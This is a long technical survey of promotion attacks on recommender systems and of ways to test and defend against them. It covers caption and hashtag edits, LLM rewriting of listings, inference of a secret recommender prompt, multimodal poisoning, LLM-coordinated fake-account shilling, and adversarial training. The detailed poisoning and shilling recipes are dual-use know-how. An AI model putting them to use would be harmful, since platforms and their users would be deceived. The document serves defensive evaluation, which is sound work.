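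REAP builds each edit from a grammar, a list of allowed operations and their probabilities. An edit prints a caption on the cover with probability 0.85. The caption is two to five words long, takes up 8% to 22% of the cover's height, and comes from a list of about 280 that a language model generated from titles popular with the audience. The edit also appends three hashtags, drawn from 20 keywords typical of the audience, with probability 0.85. It adds a sticker cut from a popular cover with probability 0.3, shifts the colours towards those of a popular cover with probability 0.3, and crops the cover with probability 0.2.

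Each edited upload then passes through a simulated platform channel, which applies H.264 video compression, rescales the picture to a width of 540 to 1,080 pixels, crops it to the 9:16 phone format half the time, and finally applies JPEG compression. The settings vary at random because a creator can't know which ones the platform will use.

The search looks for the edit with the highest rank-percentile gain, averaged over 500 users from the audience and four random passes through the channel. Using several passes favours edits that generally survive processing over those that suit only one compression setting.

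REAP first draws 120 edits from the grammar and keeps the best. It then leaves that edit's caption, sticker and hashtags unchanged and uses the other 80 of its 200 queries to tune continuous settings such as the caption's position and size. The tuning method, CMA-ES, needs no gradient. It draws eight variants at a time from a normal distribution centred on its current guess, then shifts and reshapes the distribution to favour the variants that scored best. Most of the gain came from sampling. On one ranker, sampling alone gained 28.4 points, and tuning raised the gain to 32.0.

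Each query averages 2,000 ranks, so attacking one video for one audience with the budget of 200 queries involves 400,000 ranks. Real creators can rarely see such data, but they may not need it, because an edit chosen on a substitute model, without querying the ranker under attack, still gained 24.0 points.

### What random words achieve

Wang and colleagues attacked 300 new videos from the MicroLens-100K data set, each for three audiences. They scored the final edits on 1,000 users per audience who were not used in the search, with fresh passes through the channel. As a random control, they ran the same search with the same budget but replaced every caption and hashtag with random words from the data set's titles.

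The table covers rankers built on the public image-and-text encoders CLIP and SigLIP, and a hybrid that also learns identifiers for videos with a viewing history. Gains are in rank-percentile points, and reach is the share of the audience whose top 500 includes the video.

| Measure | CLIP | SigLIP | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from REAP | 34.3 | 32.0 | 19.3 |
| Gain from the random control | 26.3 | 25.7 | 12.2 |
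| REAP's gain among other users | 26.2 | 25.6 | 9.3 |
| Reach before and after REAP | 1.1% → 17.0% | 1.5% → 15.2% | 1.7% → 7.9% |

On SigLIP, a gain of 32.0 points moves a video up about 6,300 places. Random words produced 25.7 of those points, or 80%. Edits that the search chose for one audience also produced a gain of 25.6 points among users outside it. Most of the effect is therefore generic uplift, which doesn't depend on matching the edit to the audience. The ranker scores certain visible edits too highly, and the search finds them. Meaningful captions and hashtags add only 6.3 points, so a platform that blocked captions that misdescribe a video would still have most of the problem.

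The control used random words, but the search still kept the best of 120 edits and tuned it, so the result doesn't show that any random caption would work. In the title experiments, praise words added without a search never raised exposure, which suggests that this selection matters, although those experiments used a different kind of recommender. A third group of edits, drawn at random and never selected, would separate the effect of searching from the effect of having a caption. The control also replaced only the words, so stickers and colours borrowed from covers that the audience liked may still have helped.

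In a smaller pilot, cover text and hashtags each gained 15 to 20 points on the CLIP and SigLIP rankers and about 30 together, while improving the picture alone gained nothing. Blurring the text on covers reduced the gain only from 33.2 points to 29.6 on the first 100 targets, because the titles and hashtags still reached the ranker. Rankers trained to resist such edits did better, but they still lost 13 to 16 points or made noticeably worse recommendations.

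By contrast, re-encoding cut the reach of a pixel attack with full access to the SigLIP ranker from 91.5% to 0.6%. Compression discards fine detail but has to keep captions legible, so a platform that tested only pixel noise might wrongly conclude that re-encoding had made it safe. An attacker might also recover some of the lost reach by optimizing the pixels through a simulation of the channel, as REAP does with its captions.

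Several choices in the experiment favour the attacker. The ranker receives the added caption word for word, as if the platform's text recognition never made a mistake. Reach counts the top 500, far more videos than anyone scrolls through. The experiment has no second-stage ranker that might push the video back down, and no human judges assessed whether the edited covers looked acceptable.

### Training a model to rewrite descriptions

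Product descriptions leave room for longer edits. Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, trained a small language model to rewrite them. In the first phase the model learns from the catalogue's own descriptions, so that it writes in the right style. The second phase adds a penalty for every sampled user u and target item i:

max(M(u) − s(u, i) + 0.01, 0)

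Here s(u, i) is item i's score for user u, and M(u) is the highest score the recommender gives any item for that user. The penalty disappears once the target leads by 0.01, so training doesn't keep raising the item's score for users who would already see it first.

With full access, the attacker uses the recommender's own scores and gradients. In the black-box version, the attacker trains a substitute recommender on the responses to up to 250,000 calls, made by as many as 5,000 fake accounts with up to 50 calls each. The attacker also has to know what type of recommender the platform runs. Oh and colleagues tested both versions on Amazon books, Amazon electronics and MovieLens films, rewriting 1% of the items each time. The table gives the average rank of those items, where a lower number is better for the seller.

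| Recommender and data | Original | Plain GPT-4 rewrite | Trained, full access | Trained, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF, books | 542.5 | 579.4 | 366.0 | 385.0 |
| UniSRec, books | 552.1 | 522.8 | 394.8 | 456.5 |
| AMR, books | 549.0 | 542.6 | 497.1 | 529.2 |
| FDSA, books | 550.4 | 549.7 | 514.7 | 540.1 |
| HybridMF, electronics | 871.6 | 760.8 | 539.9 | 726.5 |
| HybridMF, films | 118.4 | 107.3 | 73.9 | 92.4 |

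An average rank of 550 is probably near the middle of the list, even though the books data set has about 10,000 items. The roughly 100 target books held about 9% to 11% of the top-20 places before the attack. That share and the average rank are both close to what chance would give if the target books competed with about 1,000 others. If so, the best attack moved the average book from the middle of the list to a third of the way down. On HybridMF, the rewritten books then took 56% of the top-20 places.

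The column for plain GPT-4 rewrites is a control, because any seller can ask a chatbot for a better description. On HybridMF with books, the plain rewrite made the ranking worse, so the trained rewriter's gain came from optimizing against the recommender. For electronics, the plain rewrite gained 111 places and the black-box attack 145, so a seller could get about three-quarters of the black-box gain without attacking the recommender. FDSA changed least, which Oh and colleagues attribute to its heavy reliance on item identifiers.

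Five evaluators picked the most realistic description from each of 100 sets of three. They chose the trained rewriter's version 32 times and a rewrite by GPT-2, an older language model, nine times. The originals presumably won most of the rest. Some rewritten descriptions also contained invented facts, which could bring a seller complaints and returns that a ranking test doesn't measure.

### Attacking without knowing the prompt

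Some newer recommenders put the user's history into a written prompt and ask a language model to predict the next item. The platform keeps the prompt secret. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, assume the attacker knows neither the prompt nor the model. Their attack, PUDA, requires a fifth of the platform's interaction data, a limited number of queries that return only recommendation lists, and fake accounts equal to 2% of the users.

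PUDA uses GPT-4o to guess instructions that could explain the observed data. It scores each guess by how well a substitute model given those instructions predicts users' next items, then combines and alters the best guesses until the score stops improving. The substitute also learns from slightly altered histories that the attacker has sent to the real recommender. PUDA then rewrites the target's title in the style of popular items and of obscure items that the substitute recommends unusually often. It accepts a rewrite only if the title stays close to the original in meaning and wording. Finally, it generates histories for the fake accounts that include the target but otherwise resemble those of real users.

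The targets were the five least popular items in each data set. On Amazon beauty products, PUDA raised HR@10 from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, or from about four to 16 of the 40,226 users, using some 800 fake accounts. On Steam, a games platform, HR@50 rose from 0.084% to 0.164%, roughly what an item would get if the catalogue were ranked at random. On Goodreads, a book review site, HR@10 stayed at zero and HR@50 reached 0.066%, no higher than PuncAttack had achieved without fake accounts by inserting punctuation into the titles.

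PUDA shows that a secret prompt is not a complete defence. But the absolute numbers are too small to show that an unpopular item can reach many people this way, so reporting only the fourfold increase would be misleading. The headline figures also combine the effects of the new titles and the fake accounts, so they are weak evidence of what the text contributes by itself.

### Poisoning text and pictures together

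*VENOMREC* reports much larger effects under different assumptions. The attacker knows which public encoders the recommender builds on but doesn't have its trained weights. The attacker also controls 0.1% of the users (about 39 accounts in the Amazon clothing data), including their histories and the reviews and pictures they post. The recommender then trains on this data.

The attack averages the vectors of popular items in the target's category and tries to move the target's vector toward that average. It uses a copy of the public encoders to find which words and image regions most influence the combined vector. It then alternates between image and text, changing the image features slightly, swapping words to suit them, and recalculating which parts matter. Coordinating the changes is important because a recommender that uses both text and images can partly correct for a change in only one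 of them.

Across the clothing, sports and toys data, the target reached the top 20 of 73% of users on average. On MicroLens, the share was about 99% in the setting without task-specific examples. An experiment on clothing added the attack's parts one at a time:

| Parts of the attack | Share of users with the target in their top 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Planted histories | 26.7% |
| Histories and image changes | 41.7% |
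| Histories, image changes and text changes | 56.2% |
| The same, with image and text coordinated | 71.7% |

More than a third of the effect thus came from the planted histories, with the item's content untouched. In a second experiment, using a larger language model and the toys data, the full attack reached 96.5% of users, while inserting the target at random positions in the compromised users' histories reached 95.4%. On the smaller model, the full attack reached 86.7% and random insertion reached 6.2%. How much the full attack improves on random insertion can therefore depend on the model tested.

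The image changes are also less realistic than the text changes, because they alter the encoder's output rather than a photograph itself. An attacker would still have to find pictures that produce those features and survive an upload. Removing rare words from the poisoned text reduced the clothing result only from 71.7% to 68.2%, and a filter for unusual user histories made no difference.

### Running a fair test

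A platform can start by listing which fields its upload form lets a seller change, and how many characters and hashtags it allows. The search for attacks should use only edits the form allows, and reject any that no seller would want. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, TextFooler replaced the brand name of an eyebrow pencil with the word "color", which might raise the item's rank but would be unlikely to help sell it. People should check a sample of the successful edits, since automatic similarity scores can miss such problems.

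Every candidate should then go through the platform's real processing, several times if the settings vary. The unedited item should go through it too, because otherwise testers may mistake the effect of re-encoding for an effect of the edit.

The control needs the same number of queries as the attack, because trying more edits produces a higher-scoring one even if the words mean nothing. For titles and covers, the control can use random words, as in REAP. It is also useful to compare attacks on descriptions with a plain chatbot rewrite, and poisoning attacks with the same number of accounts with unaltered content. The platform should report the attack and control results side by side instead of subtracting one from the other, because if random words gain 25.7 points, the platform is exposed to that full gain. The comparison explains where the exposure comes from, which helps in choosing a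 remedy.

The users who score the final edit must be different from those who guided the search. Suppose that 120 edits have no real effect, but each moves individual users' rankings up or down by about 25 percentile points. Averaged over 500 users, the best of the 120 would appear to gain nearly 3 points by luck. With only 20 users, it would appear to gain about 14. Scoring the winner on new users removes this bias.

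Retraining the ranker a few times with different random seeds is also worthwhile. For one ranker that Wang and colleagues trained to resist REAP, the attack's gain ranged from 13.3 to 19.6 points depending only on the seed. A difference of a few points between two defences may therefore be due to the seed.

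## Testing user histories and fake accounts

A seller who can't raise an item's rank by editing the item can try to change the record of who clicked what. The usual method is to open fake accounts, have each one click the target item and some other items, called fillers, and wait for the platform to retrain its recommender. The fillers make the account look ordinary and determine which real users the recommender will associate with the target.

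### Choosing clicks before the platform trains

The attacker chooses the clicks, the platform trains on them, and only then does the target's hit rate change. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, write this as one problem inside another:

choose X̂ to minimize A(θ*), where θ* minimizes T(X, θ) + T(X̂, θ)

Here X contains the real users' clicks, X̂ contains the fake users' clicks, and θ stands for the model's parameters. T is the platform's training loss, and A is a loss that falls as the target item's score rises relative to other items' scores for real users. Attackers rarely have the platform's model, so they solve the problem for a substitute model.

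Testing every possible attack is infeasible. In an experiment on Gowalla, a data set of people's check-ins at venues, 131 fake accounts could each visit or skip about 14,000 venues. That makes about 1.8 million yes-or-no choices, or about 2^1,800,000 possible attacks, and testing each one requires training a model.

A gradient would show which choices to change:

dA/dX̂ = ∂A/∂X̂ + ∂A/∂θ* · ∂θ*/∂X̂

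In most embedding models, ∂A/∂X̂ is zero because fake clicks affect real users' scores only through training. The attacker therefore needs ∂θ*/∂X̂, the effect of each fake click on the trained parameters. To compute it exactly, the attacker has to work backwards through every training step, using a copy of the parameters saved at each one. With one gigabyte of parameters and 10,000 steps, the copies would take up ten terabytes.

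Tang and colleagues found that earlier attacks had ignored this term, which made them weaker. An approximation that takes less computation works backwards through only the last few training steps. In a simulation with 900 real users, 100 fake ones and 300 items, going through all 100 steps gave the target item an HR@10 of 0.568, and going through about five gave 0.368. Both figures are high because a tenth of the accounts were fake and the attacker had the victim's own model. On a different substitute model, a neural network that takes the clicks as input, a partial gradient calculation produced a stronger attack than the full one.

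### When rounding spoils the best profile

Gradients require values that can change gradually, but an account either clicks an item or doesn't. The common remedy is relaxation, which lets each click take any value between 0 and 1 during the search and converts the values to 0 or 1 afterwards. Tang and colleagues turned every value of at least 0.2 into a click. They suggest trying several thresholds to find the most damaging one, though sometimes none works well.

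Suppose a recommender represents an account by the sum of the vectors of the films it has clicked, and training pulls the target film's vector towards the vectors of accounts that clicked it. The attacker wants a fake account to resemble an audience whose average vector is (1.2, 0.55, 0). The fake account's sum excludes the target, and the attacker can choose from three filler films, A = (1, 0, 0.2), B = (1, 0, −0.2) and C = (0, 1, 0). A and B are similar.

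| Profile | Account's vector | Distance from the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Best fractional profile: 0.6 A, 0.6 B, 0.55 C | (1.2, 0.55, 0) | 0 |
| Rounded at 0.5: A, B, C | (2, 1, 0) | 0.92 |
| Two largest values: A, B | (2, 0, 0) | 0.97 |
| A alone | (1, 0, 0.2) | 0.62 |
| Best real profile: A, C | (1, 1, 0.2) | 0.53 |

The fractional profile splits a single purpose between A and B, so rounding both up is redundant. A threshold can't separate them because their values are equal. Taking the largest values doesn't help either, because C has the smallest value but belongs in both of the best profiles, A with C and B with C.

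A tester can often repair such a profile by removing or swapping one item at a time and keeping any change that helps. Here, removing B from the rounded profile gives the best profile in one step. Building the profile greedily from nothing also works in this example. Attackers can use the same greedy search to add items to a single real user's history.

### Fake accounts for a deep recommender

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on NeuMF, a recommender that combines an inner product with a neural network. The attacker starts with the full table of users' ratings. In most of the experiments, each fake account rates the target item and up to 30 filler items.

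The hit rate is a poor guide for a search, because it stays constant until the target enters someone's list and then jumps. The attack replaces it with a loss for each user u who hasn't rated the target t:

l(u) = max(min log ŷ(u, i) − log ŷ(u, t), −κ)

Here ŷ is a predicted score, and the minimum is over the items i in the user's current top ten. If the lowest-scoring of these has a score of 0.5 and the target has 0.1, the loss is ln 5, or about 1.6. With κ = 0, the loss reaches zero once the target is on the list. Huang and colleagues set κ = 1, so the loss keeps falling until the target's score is about 2.7 times that of the lowest-scoring item. This is meant to give the attack some margin when the platform trains its own model.

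The next step is to relax the ratings. A fake account's ratings y can take any value from 0 to the maximum, and the attacker minimizes

G(y) = ‖y‖² + η · Σ l(u)

The term ‖y‖² replaces the limit on how many items an account may rate, and η sets the weight given to promotion. Minimizing G directly would still require retraining the recommender after every small change to y, perhaps thousands of times for each fake account.

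The attack avoids this by building a model in which it has already succeeded and then finding a profile that fits that model, rather than working out what model a given profile would produce. The attacker adds a fake account that has rated only the target, trains a copy of the recommender normally, and then continues training with the loss T + λG(ŷ), where ŷ is the copy's prediction of the fake account's ratings. This loss depends directly on the copy's parameters, so ordinary training can reduce it. Huang and colleagues call the resulting copy the poison model.

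The attack ranks items by predicted rating times a weight and uses the top items as fillers. Each item's weight starts at 1, and the attack multiplies it by δ each time it uses the item as a filler. With δ = 0.9, an item used three times is ranked at 73% of its predicted rating, so later accounts tend to use different fillers and connect the target to more of the catalogue. The attack can still choose two near-duplicates for the same account, as in the film example.

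Finally, the attack draws each filler's rating from a normal distribution fitted to earlier ratings and rounds it to a whole number. It gives the target the maximum rating. The NeuMF model in these tests converted every rating to 1, so the ratings chosen could help disguise the account but had no effect on the promotion. The attacker adds the profile to the data and repeats the process for the next account.

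### What the accounts achieved

The experiments used two sets of film ratings, MovieLens-100K (943 users) and MovieLens-1M (6,040 users), and a set of music data from Last.fm (701 users after filtering). The table gives HR@10 when there are 5% as many fake accounts as real users. The random attack picks fillers at random, the bandwagon attack includes some popular ones, and the factorization attack optimizes its profiles for an older, simpler type of recommender.

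| Data and target | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | Factorization | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, random item | 0.0025 | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0090 | 0.0151 |
| MovieLens-100K, unpopular item | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 | 0.0033 | 0.0206 |
| Last.fm, random item | 0.0024 | 0.0216 | 0.0176 | 0.0210 | 0.0243 |
| Last.fm, unpopular item | 0.0003 | 0.0118 | 0.0094 | 0.0118 | 0.0161 |
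| MovieLens-1M, random item | 0.0017 | 0.0069 | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0099 |
| MovieLens-1M, unpopular item | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0034 | 0.0029 | 0.0060 |

Each list has ten places, so the average item in a catalogue of N items has a hit rate of about 10/N, which is 0.006 for MovieLens-100K and 0.003 for MovieLens-1M. The attack is strong by this standard, because it gives an item that nobody saw two to three times the exposure of an average one. But it reaches few people. On MovieLens-1M, 302 fake accounts put an unpopular film into about 36 users' lists, or about one user for every eight accounts.

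The effect nearly disappears with fewer accounts. On MovieLens-100K, adding nine fake accounts, or 1% of the number of real users, raised a random film's hit rate from 0.0025 to 0.0046, which means the film was recommended to about two more users. On Last.fm, random filler items produced most of the effect of optimized ones, so a tester who measures only the optimized attack could easily overestimate the skill needed to cause this damage.

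The attack was hardly weaker when the attacker knew less about the users. With 30% of the MovieLens-1M ratings, it still reached a hit rate of 0.0092 for random films. But even partial access can be a strong assumption. *Spattack* (2025), which studies recommenders trained without pooling users' data, argues that many attacks need all or much of the interaction record, which is often private or scattered.

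Huang and colleagues also trained a detector on 300 real and 300 fake accounts, using features such as how far a user's ratings differ from each film's average. It flags suspicious accounts, finds films that many of them gave the top rating, and removes the flagged accounts that gave those ratings. On MovieLens-100K with 5% fake accounts, this reduced the attack's hit rate for random films from 0.0151 to 0.0067. But the detector missed 23% of the fake accounts and flagged 13% of the real ones, so with 943 real users and 47 fake ones it would remove about 36 fake accounts and 122 real ones. It also had an advantage because its training data included fake accounts made by the same attack.

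### Recruiting real users

An attacker may not need fake accounts. *Revisiting Item Promotion in GNN-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Wang, Liu and Shen, 2023) considers a seller who persuades a few real users to rate an item, for instance by sending them vouchers, and must choose which users to persuade.

The attack targets LightGCN, which treats users and items as points in a graph and each click as an edge between them. LightGCN computes a user's vector by adding up the vectors of the items the user clicked, and an item's vector by adding up those of its users, with smaller weights for points that have many edges. It repeats this a few times and combines the results, so each vector also reflects neighbours of neighbours. The graph is part of the model's input, so a new edge can change recommendations before any retraining. The attack therefore works as evasion at first and as poisoning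 once the platform retrains.

The seller can change at most Δ entries in the table of clicks, which is a limit on L0 distance. Finding the best Δ edges is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The attack instead treats each missing edge as a number that could rise gradually from 0 and uses the gradient to estimate how quickly the promotion objective would improve as that edge gained weight. It then adds the Δ edges with the largest positive estimates. Like HotFlip's estimates for word swaps, these can be inaccurate for a change as large as a whole edge. The attack also scores each edge separately, so it can pick two users who both lead to the same audience.

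This version of Gowalla has 29,858 users and 40,981 venues, so the full gradient has about 1.2 billion entries. Wang, Liu and Shen found that, in well-trained models, the entries for the target's edges are larger than the others, so they compute only those, one per user.

The objective rewards a higher ln σ(s) for the target, where s is the target's score for a user, and penalizes the items in that user's top 50. Before computing the gradient, the attack masks out every user for whom σ(s) is below 0.95. Wang, Liu and Shen explain that this removes noise and keeps the users whose lists the target can realistically enter. Another possible reason is that the search would otherwise focus mostly on users who will never see the item. The slope of ln σ(s) is 1 − σ(s), so without the mask a user at σ(s) = 0.05 has a weight of 0.95, while one at 0.97 has a weight of only 0.03.

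The table gives the average number of users, not counting the recruits, who had the target in their top 50. The targets came from the tenth percentile of popularity. The seller recruited seven users on Gowalla and 17 on Yelp, a set of business reviews.

| Whom the seller recruits | Gowalla | Gowalla, retrained | Yelp | Yelp, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | 0.7 | 8.8 | 0 | 5.0 |
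| The most active users | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Users with the highest scores for the item | 9.1 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| Users chosen by the masked gradient | 41.4 | 23.4 | 60.6 | 23.1 |

The most active users make poor recruits, probably because LightGCN gives less weight to each edge of a user with many clicks. Retraining reduced the masked attack's reach by 43% on Gowalla and 62% on Yelp, while random recruits did better than they had before retraining. A test that skips retraining can therefore exaggerate both the attack's reach and its advantage over simpler alternatives.

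After retraining, each recruit on Gowalla put the venue in about three other users' top 50. This is far more than each fake account achieved on MovieLens, although a top-50 list is easier to enter than a top ten. The promoted venue was still less visible than an average venue, which appears in about 36 users' top 50. With 12 recruits and no retraining, it reached 118 users. This attacker has the trained model and the whole graph, which few sellers could obtain. But the recruits are real people with real histories, so a detector looking for invented profiles would have little to find.

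### Attacks on current recommenders

In *IndirectAD* (2025), Mao, Wang and colleagues try to reduce the number of fake accounts an attack needs. They promote an easier-to-promote "trigger" item to the intended audience and have fake accounts click both it and the target, so that the recommender links the two. On Amazon books, ten fake accounts among roughly 22,000 users raised the target's HR@20 in the intended audience, a group with similar tastes, from zero to 1.14%. An earlier attack by Tang and colleagues left it at zero with the same number of accounts. The hit rates for this group are all multiples of about 0.095%, which would fit an audience of 1,050 people, so 1.14% is probably 12 people. Even so, a platform can't assume that a handful of fake accounts is harmless when it chooses how many a certificate such as PORE should cover.

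The effect of an attack is also harder to separate from noise when it uses few accounts. On MovieLens-1M, three accounts raised one recommender's HR@20 from 5.36% to 6.51%, but the hit rate without any attack differed by nearly half a percentage point between two sets of runs. Mao and colleagues add that their results are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms.

Language models can now run the fake accounts. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) use one model to coordinate a group of accounts and adjust the campaign according to the recommendations those accounts receive. For unpopular films on MovieLens-100K, the attack reached an HR@10 of 0.035 on NeuMF, compared with 0.0125 for the best earlier attack under the same budget and 0.0022 without an attack. On Amazon data, the best result was 0.016.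 Stronger language models improved the attack, with diminishing gains. Average HR@10 rose from 0.022 with a 2-billion-parameter model to 0.037 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.042 with Claude Opus 4.5.

The largest effects occur in generative recommenders, a newer kind of system that writes out the code of the next item piece by piece, much as a chatbot writes a sentence. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) plant fake histories in which a popular trigger item comes immediately before the target. They query the recommender to find items that often lead to the trigger, and place these at the start of the fake histories. The table shows the rise in HR@10, in percentage points, for users whose latest click was the trigger, when 1% of the training histories were fake.

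| Planted history | Amazon industrial | Amazon office | MicroLens videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, target | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Random items, trigger, target | 43.3 | 33.5 | 9.8 |
| Chosen items, trigger, target | 52.4 | 33.9 | 23.0 |

On the office data, placing the trigger before the target achieved nearly the whole effect. With half as many fake histories, the full attack still gained between 21.5 and 36.7 points. These gains apply only to users who have just clicked the trigger. If 0.2% of users had done so, a 52-point rise would affect about 0.1% of all users. An average over all users could hide such an attack, so a tester should also measure the target's hit rate after each popular item.

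### Reading detection results

Detectors had trouble with all three recent attacks, but some of the figures reflect the detectors' settings more than the attacks. Against AlignPoison, a detector set to flag 1% of real users caught at most 1.2% of the fake ones, hardly better than flagging accounts at random.

Mao and colleagues report an AUC of at most 0.22 for one detector. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The detector therefore usually rated fake accounts as less suspicious than real ones, and reversing its scores would have given an AUC of at least 0.78. A simpler detector, which measured how often the items in a profile occur together, reached 0.72 against the strongest version of the attack. When only 30% of the fake accounts clicked both items, the simpler detector's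 AUC fell to 0.61, but the target's hit rate also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

On MovieLens-100K, the five detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested caught 30% to 35% of the accounts run by their coordinated group, compared with 74% to 89% for an earlier attack that also used a language model. The detectors' overall accuracy against the new attack was 36% to 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Retraining or recalibrating them on simulated campaigns might therefore recover some of the loss, at least until the attacker adapts again.

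## Training on perturbed embeddings and inputs

Adversarial training aims to make the ranker itself harder to fool, which image filters and fake-account detectors do not do. At each training step, the platform attacks its own model, then adjusts the parameters so that the model ranks well despite the attack. Researchers usually try this defence first because it works with any model that has gradients and adds nothing to the deployed system.

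### Perturbing the embeddings

He, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, applied the idea to matrix factorization, which scores an item by the inner product of its vector and the user's. Adding noise to an identifier is meaningless, so they perturbed the vectors. They measured the damage with NDCG, which is higher when the recommender ranks an item the user chose closer to the top. On the Gowalla dataset, moving every vector by 0.4 in directions chosen to do harm lowered NDCG by 21.2%, compared with 1.6% when they moved the vectors equally far in random directions.

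Their training method, APR, chooses the parameters Θ to minimize

L(Θ) + λ · L(Θ + Δ*), where Δ* maximizes L(Θ + Δ) subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the BPR loss, which decreases as clicked items score higher relative to unclicked ones, and λ is the weight of the adversarial term. Computing Δ* exactly is intractable, so APR approximates the loss as linear near the current parameters and takes one step of length ε along its gradient.

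Suppose a user has the vector (0.8, 0.6), an item they clicked has (0.7, 0.6) and one they didn't click has (0.4, 0.2). The clicked item scores 0.92 and the other scores 0.44, a lead of 0.48. With ε = 0.1 for each vector, the attack makes the clicked item less like the user and the other item more like them. It also turns the user's vector away from the clicked item. The table shows one update with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, ignoring the penalty on large parameters.

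| Stage | User | Clicked item | Other item | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.70, 0.60) | (0.40, 0.20) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Start, under attack | (0.74, 0.52) | (0.62, 0.54) | (0.48, 0.26) | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| After the update | (0.82, 0.63) | (0.76, 0.65) | (0.34, 0.15) | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| After the update, under a new attack | (0.75, 0.55) | (0.68, 0.58) | (0.42, 0.22) | 0.41 | 0.51 |

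An ordinary BPR step would have raised the lead to 0.57, so at this stage adversarial training acts much like a larger ordinary step. The methods differ more when the lead is large. At a lead of 4, the ordinary loss weights the update by 0.02. If an attack can cut that lead to 1, the loss under attack still weights the update by 0.27, so training keeps widening leads that an attacker could shrink. Because ε is fixed, the model can also lower the loss under attack just by making all its vectors longer, and only the penalty on large parameters discourages this.

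APR was mainly meant to improve recommendation accuracy, and it did so by 11.2% on average over BPR. The attack used in training is designed to disrupt the order of every pair of items rather than promote one item, so this result is little evidence of how well APR resists promotion attacks.

### Perturbing image features

Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, moved the perturbation to the features of an item's picture. During the attack, their model, AMR, computes the score

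s(u, i) = p(u) · (q(i) + E(c(i) + Δ(i)))

where p(u) and q(i) are vectors learned for the user and the item, c(i) is the image encoder's output, and E is a matrix that shrinks it. As in APR, Δ tries to maximize the BPR loss, and training minimizes the loss with and without it.

Perturbing the pixels would have been closer to what a seller can do, but it would have meant training the whole encoder on sparse click data, which takes far more computation and risks overfitting. AMR therefore leaves the encoder unchanged, so although training can teach E to give less weight to fragile features, a small change to the pixels can still move c(i) a long way.

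Liu and Larson tested AMR against their image attacks. On the Amazon men's clothing data, the insider attack raised the average HR@5 of cold items from 0.0013 to 0.7476, or from about 45 users to 25,600. This was nearly three times the hit rate of the same attack on VBPR, which has no adversarial training. On Tradesy, the attack raised HR@5 to 0.2858, more than three times the VBPR figure. AMR made little difference to the expert attack, though pasting in a picture of jeans no longer helped the shoes on Amazon.

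AMR also recommended more accurately than VBPR, with an HR@5 of 0.0289 compared with 0.0191 for items that Amazon users had actually chosen. AMR may have learned to make more use of images, which would help both honest and dishonest sellers. However, Liu and Larson describe their version as perturbing the model's parameters during training, as APR does, instead of the image features, so the result may not carry over exactly to the original method.

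### Coordinating images and text

When an item has both a picture and a description, the attack used in training has to perturb both. Xian and colleagues found that the users who contribute most to the image gradient often overlap little with those who contribute most to the text gradient, so the combined perturbation works poorly on both groups. Training against this weak attack could leave the model exposed to a stronger one.

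Their method, UAT-MC, perturbs the image and text embeddings of both items in each training pair, which makes every item a possible target. While searching for the perturbations, it maximizes

L′ + α · [cos(Γv₊, Γt₊) + cos(Γv₋, Γt₋)]

Here L′ is the BPR loss under attack, Γv and Γt are its gradients for the image and the text, and + and − mark the clicked and unclicked items. The cosines reward perturbations for which the two gradients point the same way. In training, each perturbation's length was limited to 10% of the length of the embedding it altered.

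Xian and colleagues then promoted 100 items with five interactions each. The table gives the items' average HR@50 before and after a PGD attack that also coordinated image and text. MMGCN is a recommender that works on a graph of users and items.

| Recommender and data | Ordinary training | UAT-MC | Change in NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR, baby products | 0.667% → 4.143% | 0.621% → 1.544% | −6% |
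| VBPR, sports | 0.025% → 7.279% | 0.024% → 0.026% | −12% |
| VBPR, clothing | 0.036% → 1.438% | 0.030% → 0.038% | −13% |
| MMGCN, baby products | 0.622% → 3.421% | 0.479% → 0.520% | −16% |
| MMGCN, sports | 0.024% → 0.581% | 0.034% → 0.041% | −16% |
| MMGCN, clothing | 0.014% → 9.134% | 0.015% → 0.032% | −7% |

On the sports data, the attack on ordinary VBPR increased the number of users who would see an item from about nine to some 2,600. After UAT-MC, the attacked item still reached only about nine users. This is strong protection against the attack UAT-MC was trained for, but the attacker here alters embeddings directly, and the tests covered attack sizes only up to the 10% used in training.

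The reason coordination helps is less clear. Adding it to the PGD attack on baby products barely strengthened the attack, raising the hit rate from 4.111% to 4.143%. Yet for VBPR on clothing, training with coordination cut the hit rate after the attack from 0.312% to 0.038%. On the sports data, it made almost no difference.

### The same defences against real edits

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues compared these defences on MicroLens-100K using REAP, their search over edits a creator can make, including changes to captions and hashtags. To give robust training its best chance, they also built a defence called strategic training, which trains on edited uploads instead of perturbations within a ball around the embedding.

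Strategic training first pairs established videos with unrelated audiences, making 8,000 pairs, and prepares 12 edited versions of the video for each pair. Every three epochs, the current model picks the version in each set that scores highest with that audience. The loss has three parts: the ordinary recommendation loss, a penalty for any change that the chosen edit makes to the audience's average score, and a penalty for failing to reward real improvements. For the last part, training replaces half of a video with footage from one that the audience likes, and penalises the model if the score rises by less than 0.1.

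The table shows results for rankers built on SigLIP. NDCG@10 is measured on established videos, and Recall@100 is the share of cases in which a new video that the user chose appears in the top 100.

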